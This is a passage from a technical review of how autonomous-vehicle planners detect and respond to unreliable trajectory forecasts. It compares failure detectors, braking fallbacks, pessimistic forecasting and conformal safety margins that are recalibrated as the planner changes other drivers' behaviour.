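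The recorded road users in this test could not react to the plan, so most forced entries would count as collisions. A detector trained on these labels should learn to flag forced entries. That is probably the safer mistake, but the detector can't learn which drivers would have braked.

Xiong and colleagues then used the detector to trigger braking in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images of dangerous situations. Once the risk score reached a threshold, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. The planner was UniAD, with an extra step that adjusts its plans to avoid collisions. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that braked whenever UniAD's forecasts overlapped its plan. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

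| Situation | No braking added | Simple rule | RiskMonitor, signals only | RiskMonitor with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 30.0 | 14.8 |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2 | 81.6 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 23.7 |

The simple rule treats every forecast as correct, so it can't detect a bad one, but it still achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. UniAD must often have forecast the collision correctly and driven into it anyway, so most of the benefit came from using forecasts the planner already had. RiskMonitor's clearest advantage was with oncoming vehicles, where the rule barely helped. Every situation in the test was dangerous, so the test can't measure the harm from needless stops in ordinary traffic.

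*REDOUBT* checks both the plan and the scene. One network estimates how likely the scene is under the training data. Another estimates the risk that the plan leads to a collision or leaves the road, and the method combines this estimate with the planner's own confidence. It treats a decision as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is fairly certain. This catches confident plans in unfamiliar scenes, which a check of the plan alone could miss. A forced entry into a roundabout might still pass both checks, because the roundabout is familiar and a confident forecast that traffic will yield makes the plan look safe.

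### Errors that matter to the plan

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Farid, Veer and colleagues, presents a test that ignores harmless forecasting errors, such as predicting that a car will stay in its lane when it turns away from the ego vehicle.

1. The predictor produces M possible futures, and the planner calculates the cost of its chosen plan in each.
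2. As the vehicle carries out the plan, it keeps calculating the actual cost from what it observes.
3. The alarm goes off if the actual cost is at least as high as all but n of the M forecast costs.

The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose we want an alarm only when the actual cost is in the most expensive share p of the forecast distribution. The probability of a false alarm is then at most

Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(M, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(M−i)

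where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i futures out of M. With p at 5 percent, 59 sampled futures and n = 0, this comes to 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. But the corresponding limit on missed alarms is 1 minus the same number, or about 95 percent, so the theorem can't give a useful guarantee against both kinds of error at once.

In practice, both rates were fairly low. Farid and colleagues tested the method on 2,568 forecasts from nuPlan, 3.5 percent of which they had labelled by hand as containing a harmful error. With the best threshold, the alarm went off for 8.4 percent of the harmless forecasts and missed 7.9 percent of the harmful ones. An alarm that responded to any behaviour the predictor had given a low probability did much worse, with rates of 45.9 and 24.5 percent.

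Most alarms were still false because harmful errors were so rare. The percentages imply about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones, or five false for every two correct. Some false alarms are unavoidable, since even with a perfectly calibrated predictor, costs should fall in the top 5 percent of the predicted distribution about once in every 20 checks.

This test also can't detect an unreliable forecast before the planner acts on it. At the roundabout, the ego vehicle may already be in the lane by the time the actual cost shows that the other driver isn't going to yield.

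*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* tested a method that judges whether a forecast is good by comparing it with the driver's actual movements. After five time steps, the method's accuracy on unfamiliar data was between 85 and 95 percent. After 30 steps it was right every time, but by then the whole forecast period had passed. The researchers recommend this kind of test as a backup for faster methods.

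### Getting past the detector

A learned detector can fail in unfamiliar situations for the same reasons as a learned predictor. Xiong and colleagues found that the planner's internal signals contain information specific to the drive they came from, so a detector may do worse on new drives. Their reported results are only for drives that were not in the detector's training data. Between 11 and 21 percent of the collisions in their nuScenes test involved an object that the planner had failed to detect, and at a fixed false-alarm rate the signals-only version of the detector caught fewer of these collisions.

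Recognising a bad forecast may be easier than making a good one. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* trained a classifier, using only familiar scenes, to recognise forecasts with large errors. The classifier was right 85 to 99 percent of the time in three unfamiliar settings. It had apparently learned signs of error that apply almost anywhere, such as a forecast path that leaves the road or runs through a stop sign. A wrong forecast that the circulating driver will brake has no such sign because it looks like normal driving, and the paper acknowledges that the classifier could miss plausible mistakes.

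A planner that searches many plans can also defeat a fairly good detector. If it discards every plan the detector flags and tries another, it ends up selecting dangerous plans that the detector misses. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the detector's errors in place of the predictor's. Suppose the detector misses 8 percent of dangerous plans. If the planner tries ten of them and the detector's errors are independent, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one goes undetected. The real chance should be lower, because similar plans tend to produce similar errors.

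Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the detector out of the search. In Xiong and colleagues' braking experiment, UniAD chose its plan without access to the risk score, and an alarm stopped the car instead of starting another search. The problem could still return, more slowly, if engineers kept adjusting the planner until alarms became rare, because some adjustments would favour dangerous plans that the detector misses.

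### Slowing down

The simplest response to an alarm is to slow down or stop, but the consequences depend on when the alarm comes. At the roundabout line, a false alarm adds only the 10-point penalty for waiting for another gap. Once the car has pulled out, stopping leaves it in the path of the circulating car. Zoox's hard-braking collisions suggest that a detector that often stops the car for no reason could cause injuries.

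Slowing down can be the wrong choice even when the danger is real. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) simulates pedestrians who step into the road unexpectedly. The car has to slow down for a pedestrian who runs, but if the pedestrian walks slowly, it should speed up slightly and pass before the pedestrian reaches the car's lane. If it slows down instead, the two arrive together, and the car may not have time to stop.

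A planner that judged each plan by its worst forecast scored 91.9 out of 100 with the runners but 49.0 with the slow walkers. A planner that used the average cost over ordinary forecasts scored 59.2 with the runners and 100 with the walkers. A vehicle that braked at every alarm would, like the first planner, do poorly with the slow walkers. Xiong and colleagues describe their braking rule as a proof of concept and suggest that a more advanced controller could react more smoothly.

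### Switching to a simpler model of people

A vehicle could also keep driving but replace the doubtful forecast. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* uses a hand-built model of how people plan as the fallback. The model's designers listed things that drivers care about, including speed, smoothness, distance from others and progress towards a goal. The model learns from recordings how much weight drivers give to each, then forecasts the path that best satisfies them. It can't capture everything people do, but its forecasts should stay sensible on an unfamiliar road.

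The table gives the average forecast error in metres for each model alone and for two ways of switching between them. The familiar scenes are those from the test with new exits.

| Scenes | Learned predictor | Planning model | Switch when copies disagree | Switch by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| New roundabout exits | 2.96 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| New maps | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
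| Noise added to positions | 7.09 | 1.04 | 2.27 | 1.06 |

The planning model did worse than the learned predictor on familiar scenes but far better on unfamiliar ones. Using a classifier to switch between them gave nearly the best result in every test, and it beat both models on new exits and new maps. This is good evidence that a fallback can limit very large errors. However, the learned predictor was fairly basic, and both models were told which route each vehicle would follow.

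The experiment didn't test whether a robot would drive better with these forecasts. The fallback might not help with a forced entry. It assumes that people try to avoid collisions, so it would probably still forecast that the circulating driver brakes when a car pulls out ahead, which is the same optimistic forecast it was meant to replace.

### Assuming worse behaviour

The vehicle can also use deliberately pessimistic forecasts all the time, which doesn't require a detector. *RAP* (risk-aware prediction; Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) trains a predictor to exaggerate the probability of outcomes that would be bad for the ego vehicle's plan.

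They set the amount of exaggeration with a measure called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. For a chosen level σ between 0 and 1, this is the average cost of the worst 1 − σ share of possible futures. If p is the original forecast and q the pessimistic one, training aims for

E_q[cost] = CVaR_σ(cost under p)

while keeping q as close to p as possible. An ordinary planner that minimises average cost will then behave cautiously without any changes of its own.

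Suppose the original predictor gives the circulating driver a 95 percent chance of yielding, and σ is 0.8. The worst fifth of futures includes all of the 5 percent in which the driver keeps going, so a quarter of that fifth has a penalty of 100, the rest has none, and the average penalty is 25. The pessimistic forecast gives a 75 percent chance of yielding, and the planner waits. But if the original predictor had left out the futures in which the driver keeps going, the driver would yield in all of the worst fifth, and the pessimistic forecast would be as confident as the original.

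Nishimura and colleagues tested this with a simulated pedestrian crossing in front of a robot car. After training, they reduced the pedestrian's average speed by 25 percent. For a planner with ordinary forecasts, the collision score, which is higher when the car comes closer to a collision, rose from 0.23 to 0.44. RAP's pessimistic forecasts removed about half of this increase, giving a score of 0.34. A cautious planner with ordinary forecasts did almost as well, at 0.37, when it drew 64 sample forecasts. With only one sample, it scored 0.46, while RAP stayed at 0.34.

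The pedestrian, not the planner, caused the change in this test, so the test is only indirect evidence about planner-induced shift. Nishimura and colleagues also warn that their method may still underestimate risk at the most cautious settings. When they trained it on real Waymo recordings, they left out the ego vehicle's planned path to avoid revealing the true future. As a result, the predictor's forecasts sometimes accounted for danger on a path that the ego vehicle didn't take.

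Zhao and Soatto generate the dangerous behaviour separately for each candidate plan. They use a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a realistic path. To produce an adversarial forecast, they push each step of this process towards a path that comes close to the ego vehicle's plan. The planner then calculates

expected cost = (1 − w) · (average cost over normal forecasts) + w · (average cost over adversarial forecasts)

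with w set to 0.8, so eight of every ten forecasts are adversarial. Because the method searches for a dangerous response to the plan, it can include behaviour that the ordinary forecasts would rarely show.

Across tests with pedestrians stepping into the road and drivers running red lights, this planner scored 86.6 out of 100, compared with 83.5 for a planner that used CVaR and 79.5 for one that used the average over ordinary forecasts. The score depended on the mixture. In the test with a single pedestrian, it was 87.1 with w at 0.6 or 0.8, but fell to 62.1 when the planner considered only adversarial forecasts.

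All of these tests included someone behaving dangerously, so they favour cautious planners. Zhao and Soatto left out the standard nuPlan benchmark because all the planners they compare against score between 91 and 92 percent on it. At the roundabout, if every adversarial forecast showed the circulating driver carrying on, entering would have an expected penalty of at least 80, even if the ordinary forecasts gave a 100 percent chance that the driver would yield. The planner would rightly reject the forced entry, but it would also stay out when the driver was plainly letting it in.

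## Can retraining or recalibrating under the new planner close the gap?

A planner that assumes the worst gives up safe entries along with dangerous ones. It could keep more of the safe ones if engineers recorded traffic while the new planner was driving, then used the recordings to retrain the predictor or to measure how wide a margin its forecasts need. In simulations, repeating this process usually works better than doing it once. But most of the mathematical guarantees assume that a small change in the plan causes only a small change in what other people do. That assumption can easily fail when a driver is deciding whether to yield, because a small change in the plan can reverse the decision.

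### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Retraining changes the predictor, so the planner chooses different plans. Other drivers respond to those plans, so the recordings start to go out of date again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the term *performative prediction* for any case where a predictive model influences the outcomes it predicts. Binny and Dixit adapt their framework to robots that move among one another.

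Let θ stand for everything the predictor has learned, and D(θ) for the traffic that results when vehicles drive with that predictor. Two different things could then count as success:

stable: θ_S minimises the average error of θ in the traffic D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises the average error of θ in the traffic D(θ)

Repeated retraining can settle only at a stable point, where retraining on the latest recordings no longer changes the predictor. That predictor may not be optimal, because another might have lower error once we account for how each would change the traffic.

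A stable point is also not necessarily good for driving. Suppose drivers at the roundabout yield to 60 percent of forced entries while these are rare, but would yield to 95 percent if they met assertive robotaxis every day. If the predictor gives 60 percent, the planner waits at the line, so other drivers never get used to forced entries and the forecast stays at 60 percent. If the predictor gives 95 percent, the planner enters. This second point is just as stable and its forecasts are equally accurate, but the expected penalty is 5 points instead of 10.

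Retraining may also never settle on a stable forecast. Suppose drivers yield to 95 percent of forced entries when these are occasional, but to only 80 percent once robotaxis force their way in all the time. When the forecast is 95 percent, the robotaxis go in, and retraining on the new recordings lowers it to 80. The robotaxis then wait, drivers become more patient, and retraining on the few forced entries by other cars raises the forecast back to 95.

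### Retraining on the planner's own driving

Ross and Bagnell's bound for a model trained once contains a coefficient that can grow without limit as the policy leaves the data. Their solution is to keep collecting data:

1. Start with an initial model and compute the best policy according to it.
2. Collect a batch of samples from the real system. Take about half from a fixed source of *exploration data*, such as an expert's driving, and half from running the current policy.
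3. Add the batch to all the earlier data and fit a new model to everything.
4. Compute the best policy for the new model and return to step 2.

At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that performed best. Ross and Bagnell note that the last policy often does equally well.

In the earlier example, a model that was completely wrong about forced entries had an average training error of only 0.001. Its policy spent 20 percent of its time on forced entries, so they would make up about 10 percent of the next batch. The model's average error on that batch would be about 0.2, which is large enough to have a strong effect on training.

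The new guarantee is

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c(π′) · H · (ε_mdl + ε_rgt)

Here π̂ is the best policy found in any round, and ε_oc is now an average over rounds. The term ε_mdl is the lowest average error that any single model of the chosen type could reach on all the collected data. The term ε_rgt measures how much worse the successive models did than that single model. With a suitable training method, it shrinks towards zero over many rounds.

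The harmful coefficient c(π̂) no longer appears. The performance lost to prediction errors depends on the average of the model's error under the learned policy and its error under the comparison policy π′. Half of each batch comes from the learned policy, so training measures the model's error under that policy directly. Only c(π′) remains, and it is small if the exploration data cover what a good driver does.

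If they do, then after enough rounds either at least one policy is good or no model of the chosen type fits all the data, in which case the engineer needs a better type of model. Training only once doesn't guarantee this.

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm in a helicopter simulator with 21 state variables and four controls. They used three sources of exploration data: small random variations around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added to its commands. In two hovering tests, the iterative algorithm performed well with every source. Training on the exploration data alone, with the same number of samples, performed well with only one source in each test. The iterative algorithm also did better in a harder manoeuvre, flying four circles with the helicopter's nose pointing at the centre.

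When hovering, it eventually beat the expert controller, whose model of the helicopter was less accurate far from a perfect hover. An earlier iterative method that used the expert's data only in the first round improved for a while and then stopped. Ross and Bagnell attribute the stall to a lack of exploration, and they recommend keeping the two halves of the training data balanced. Otherwise the exploration data become a small share of the total, and the model can fit the rest well but the exploration data poorly.

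### Forced entries as training data

Retraining on the planner's own driving should also help with cues that are missing from the predictor's inputs. If a robot enters without looking for a nod, its recordings would show the true yield rate of 65 percent, instead of the 94 percent in the recordings of human drivers. But a predictor trained on equal numbers of robot and human entries, with nothing to distinguish them, would learn a rate of about 80 percent. Adding an input for whether a robot or a person was driving would avoid this.

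The robot has to force its way in to collect the data. Estimating a yield rate near 60 percent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 92 forced entries. In about 37 of those, the other driver wouldn't yield. Unlike crashes in a helicopter simulator, these entries would put people at risk.

The theory also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same chance of each result. This holds for a helicopter's physics. It can also hold when drivers react to the car in front, but not if they change their habits after months of sharing the road with robotaxis.

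Simulation could supply the missing manoeuvres without the danger. *ReSim* (2025) adds simulated non-expert actions to the training data of a driving world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* creates extra training data to suit the way a planner uses its model. A model can learn from such data how the ego vehicle moves after a sudden swerve, which mostly depends on physics. But it would also learn whatever yield rate the simulator assumes, so the data can't show how often real drivers yield.

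The helicopter results also suggest that widening the data only once is risky, since an engineer wouldn't know beforehand which exploration source would work. Random noise is an especially doubtful source of forced entries, because a car whose steering and acceleration vary slightly at random will rarely pull out decisively in front of someone.

### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Engineers can also leave the predictor alone and measure how far its forecasts miss. A common method is *split conformal prediction*, which uses recordings that the predictor didn't train on. For each recording, engineers find the largest distance between the forecast path and the true path at any moment. They sort these n errors from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable failure rate α. The margin is the kth smallest error, where

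k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 recordings and a failure rate of 10 percent, k is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. The planner then adds this margin to the usual safety distance it keeps from the forecast path at every moment.

The guarantee holds if the 99 old errors and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore within the margin. The predictor needn't be accurate, because a worse predictor gets a wider margin.

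Changing the planner breaks the exchangeability assumption. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. If the car drives slowly in every recording, the prediction errors in those recordings aren't exchangeable with the error when the car accelerates, because the pedestrian may then behave differently.

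Even adding the margin changes how the car drives, and so how people respond. New recordings then give a different margin, which changes the driving again.

### Widening the margin before the plan changes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow for the response in advance. They run the current plan many times and measure the margin q that it needs. The margin for the next plan must then satisfy

new margin ≥ q + β · (largest change in the controls)

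where β limits how far another person's path can shift for each unit of change in the ego vehicle's controls.

This is circular, because the new plan depends on the new margin. The paper breaks the circle by assuming that a small change of margin causes only a small change of plan. Multiplying β by the planner's own sensitivity gives a number κ, which limits how far other people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. If q is smaller than the old margin and κ is below 1, the smallest margin that meets the requirement is

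new margin = (q + κ · old margin) / (1 + κ)

In one of their tests, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others with an initial margin of 8 metres, a measured q of about 1.31 metres and a κ of 0.6. Ordinary recalibration would have cut the margin straight to 1.31 metres. The formula gives 3.82 metres, because a cut of 4.18 metres could shift the others' paths by up to 2.51 metres, which the formula adds to q. By the fifth update the margin was down to about 1.02 metres, and the quadcopter's reward for progress towards its goal eventually rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

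The errors stayed within the margin more than 90 percent of the time, as intended. There were no collisions, but there were none under the three simpler calibration rules either. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the changes, so this test doesn't show that the extra margin is necessary. The proof that the margin settles also doesn't cover this test, because it requires κ to be below one third.

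The other test gives better evidence. A simulated car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it, at half a metre per second when the car is one metre away. The predictor ignores this reaction. With the extra margin, the share of pedestrian paths that stayed within the margin remained at the 90 percent target, even as the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres. When the researchers recalibrated each round without the extra margin, the share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin had stabilised. The share also fell to nearly zero when they calibrated the margin only once, at about 0.54 metres.

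So calibrating once can fail badly when people react to the car. The test is weaker evidence that such failures are dangerous, because its pedestrian always moves away from the car. Many paths probably left the margin because the pedestrian stayed further away than forecast, whereas a driver who unexpectedly fails to yield comes closer.

### Repeating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly without widening the margin in advance. They run the planner with the current margin, compute a new margin from the results, and move the current margin most of the way towards the new one. They stop when the margin barely changes between rounds.

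Two constants determine whether their proof guarantees that this settles. One, L_CP, limits how much the margin can change when the paths in the traffic shift by a given amount. The other, L_MPC, limits how much those paths can shift when the margin changes. The process settles if

L_CP · L_MPC < 1

If the product is 0.5, each full update at least halves the distance to the final state. If it is 1.2, the changes could grow by a fifth with each update, and the proof no longer guarantees convergence.

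In the experiments, simulated vehicles started on a circle and had to cross it. With two vehicles, only the ego vehicle used a margin, and the researchers allowed up to 15 percent of positions to fall outside it. With three vehicles, all of them used margins, and the limit was 10 percent. A run succeeded if the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

| Vehicles | Method | Runs with a collision | Positions outside the margin | Successful runs |
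|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Two | Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two | Recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two | Retrained and recalibrated | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three | No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three | Recalibrated repeatedly | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Retrained and recalibrated | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

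A margin calibrated once could be wrong in either direction. With two vehicles it was far too wide, and the ego vehicle sometimes got stuck. With three it was too narrow, and positions fell outside it about four times as often as the limit allowed.

Binny and Dixit report that success rates improved by up to 9.6 percent. This appears to be the relative increase from 88.5 to 97.0 percent with three vehicles, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from vehicles arriving on time. With two vehicles, the share of runs with a collision rose from zero to 1.5 percent, or 3 runs in 200, while the share that ran out of time fell from 9.5 to 1.5 percent.

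With three vehicles, recalibration alone gave slightly fewer successful runs than calibrating once, and slightly more than 10 percent of positions fell outside the margin. In a longer run, the margins began to change again, so they had not settled. Retraining the predictor in every round as well gave much better results. Perhaps a wider margin can't make up for a predictor that learned from vehicles that drove differently.

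The safety guarantee applies only after the process has settled. Before that, the ego vehicle drives with margins that may be too narrow, and in the first round it has no margin at all. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer a guarantee for every round, but their method requires knowing β.

### Teams of robots

In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extend the method of widening margins in advance to teams of cooperating robots. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their errors aren't independent. The researchers therefore reduce each mission to one number for each type of robot. For example, if one robot in a team of five may exceed its margin, they use the second largest of the five errors. They then compute a margin from these numbers across many missions and widen it to allow for the next change.

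The tests used simulated robots that carried a load together, moved in formation around obstacles, or tracked a target. In all three tasks, the share of missions that met the requirement stayed above the 90 percent goal. In the formation task, leaving out the allowance for the next change pushed this share below the goal, and more robots collided. Calibrating each robot separately also failed for the aerial robots after the fifth round. Ignoring the effect of a new margin can therefore cause failures even when every robot follows a known program.

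We can't infer from these results how human drivers would behave, because the errors concern forces, accelerations and target positions, and the robots cooperate. Cherenson and Panagou derive a limit on the robots' sensitivity for the load-carrying task, but for the formation task they use values of 9.4 and 10.3 without a derivation. High values also slow the method down. With a sensitivity of 9.4, each round can close at most about a tenth of the gap between the current margin and the one the data support.

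### Limiting the change of behaviour

Another approach is to limit how much the vehicle's behaviour changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a new one optimised for performance. It caps the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe one. If the vehicle would force its way in 1 percent of the time under the safe policy and 20 percent under the new one, a cap of 5 limits forced entries to 5 percent.

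The method chooses the cap using data from the safe policy. To estimate the risk of another policy, it weights each recorded action by the ratio. Prinster and colleagues start at the safe end and loosen the cap only while every setting along the way meets the risk limit, with an allowance for the limited data. Estimating the risk at many caps and choosing the loosest that looks safe would favour caps whose risk was underestimated, as in the optimizer's curse.

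This doesn't require an estimate of how sensitive other people are. It does assume that the world responds to a given action in the same way as before, so it can't allow for drivers who change their habits. The policies also have to choose actions with known probabilities, whereas many driving planners take the best-scoring path. Small changes can also compound over a drive. If each of ten successive decisions can become at most twice as likely, a particular sequence of them can still become 1,024 times as likely. The experiments covered medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, not driving.

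### How much data the guarantees need

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need to start with a margin that they know is safe, and they suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the vehicle might use. That is possible in open air, where a quadcopter can keep 8 metres away and still make progress. At a roundabout, a margin that covers every possible reaction would probably stop the car from entering, and recordings of a waiting car provide little evidence of how drivers respond to one that enters.

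The experiments also allow 10 percent of outcomes to fall outside the margin, which is far too many for a car that meets hundreds of people a day. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, split conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 recordings. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter rule, whose guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence for the particular recordings collected, and it would need about 150 million. Cherenson and Panagou's more efficient rule would need about 30,000 for the same confidence. Engineers would have to collect new recordings each time the planner changed. The car-and-pedestrian test did this by repeating one scene 1,000 times per round, but a car in a city never meets exactly the same scene twice.

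Knowing how sensitive people are is just as hard. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β, which we can apply to their simulated pedestrian. By this formula, if the pedestrian is never closer than 0.8 metres to the car, changing the car's speed by 1 metre per second could shift the pedestrian's path by up to about 190 metres within five seconds. The pedestrian can barely walk 8 metres in that time. The formula gives such a large figure because it assumes the worst possible reaction at every step and lets the effects compound. Engineers can instead estimate β from data, as the paper allows, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

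### A driver who switches from yielding to going

All methods that rely on a sensitivity limit assume that reactions are smooth in some sense. At the roundabout, a circulating driver who keeps going has covered 40 metres after five seconds, while one who yields has not reached the crossing point, which is 24 metres from the start, so the two outcomes are at least 16 metres apart. If pulling out a hundredth of a second later changes the driver's decision, that tiny change in the plan shifts the other car's path by at least 16 metres. No finite value of β can cover an abrupt switch like this.

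Binny and Dixit's condition looks easier to meet because it concerns the whole range of drivers, who change their minds at different points. A slight change in the plan may affect only 2 in 100 of them, but even that can move the margin abruptly. Suppose the predictor always forecasts yielding, with an error of 1 metre when the driver yields and 16 metres when the driver keeps going. A margin designed to fail at most 10 percent of the time is then 1 metre if 9 percent of drivers keep going, and 16 metres if 11 percent do.

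The average path has shifted by only 0.3 metres, but the margin has grown by 15, so L_CP is at least 50. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but drivers like these don't satisfy them. The proof would then apply only if L_MPC were below 0.02, meaning that 1 metre of extra margin shifted the average path by less than 2 centimetres. The planner could alternate between the two margins. With a margin of 1 metre it enters, more drivers refuse to yield, and the margin rises to 16 metres. The planner then stays at the line, where it collects no more data on who would have yielded.
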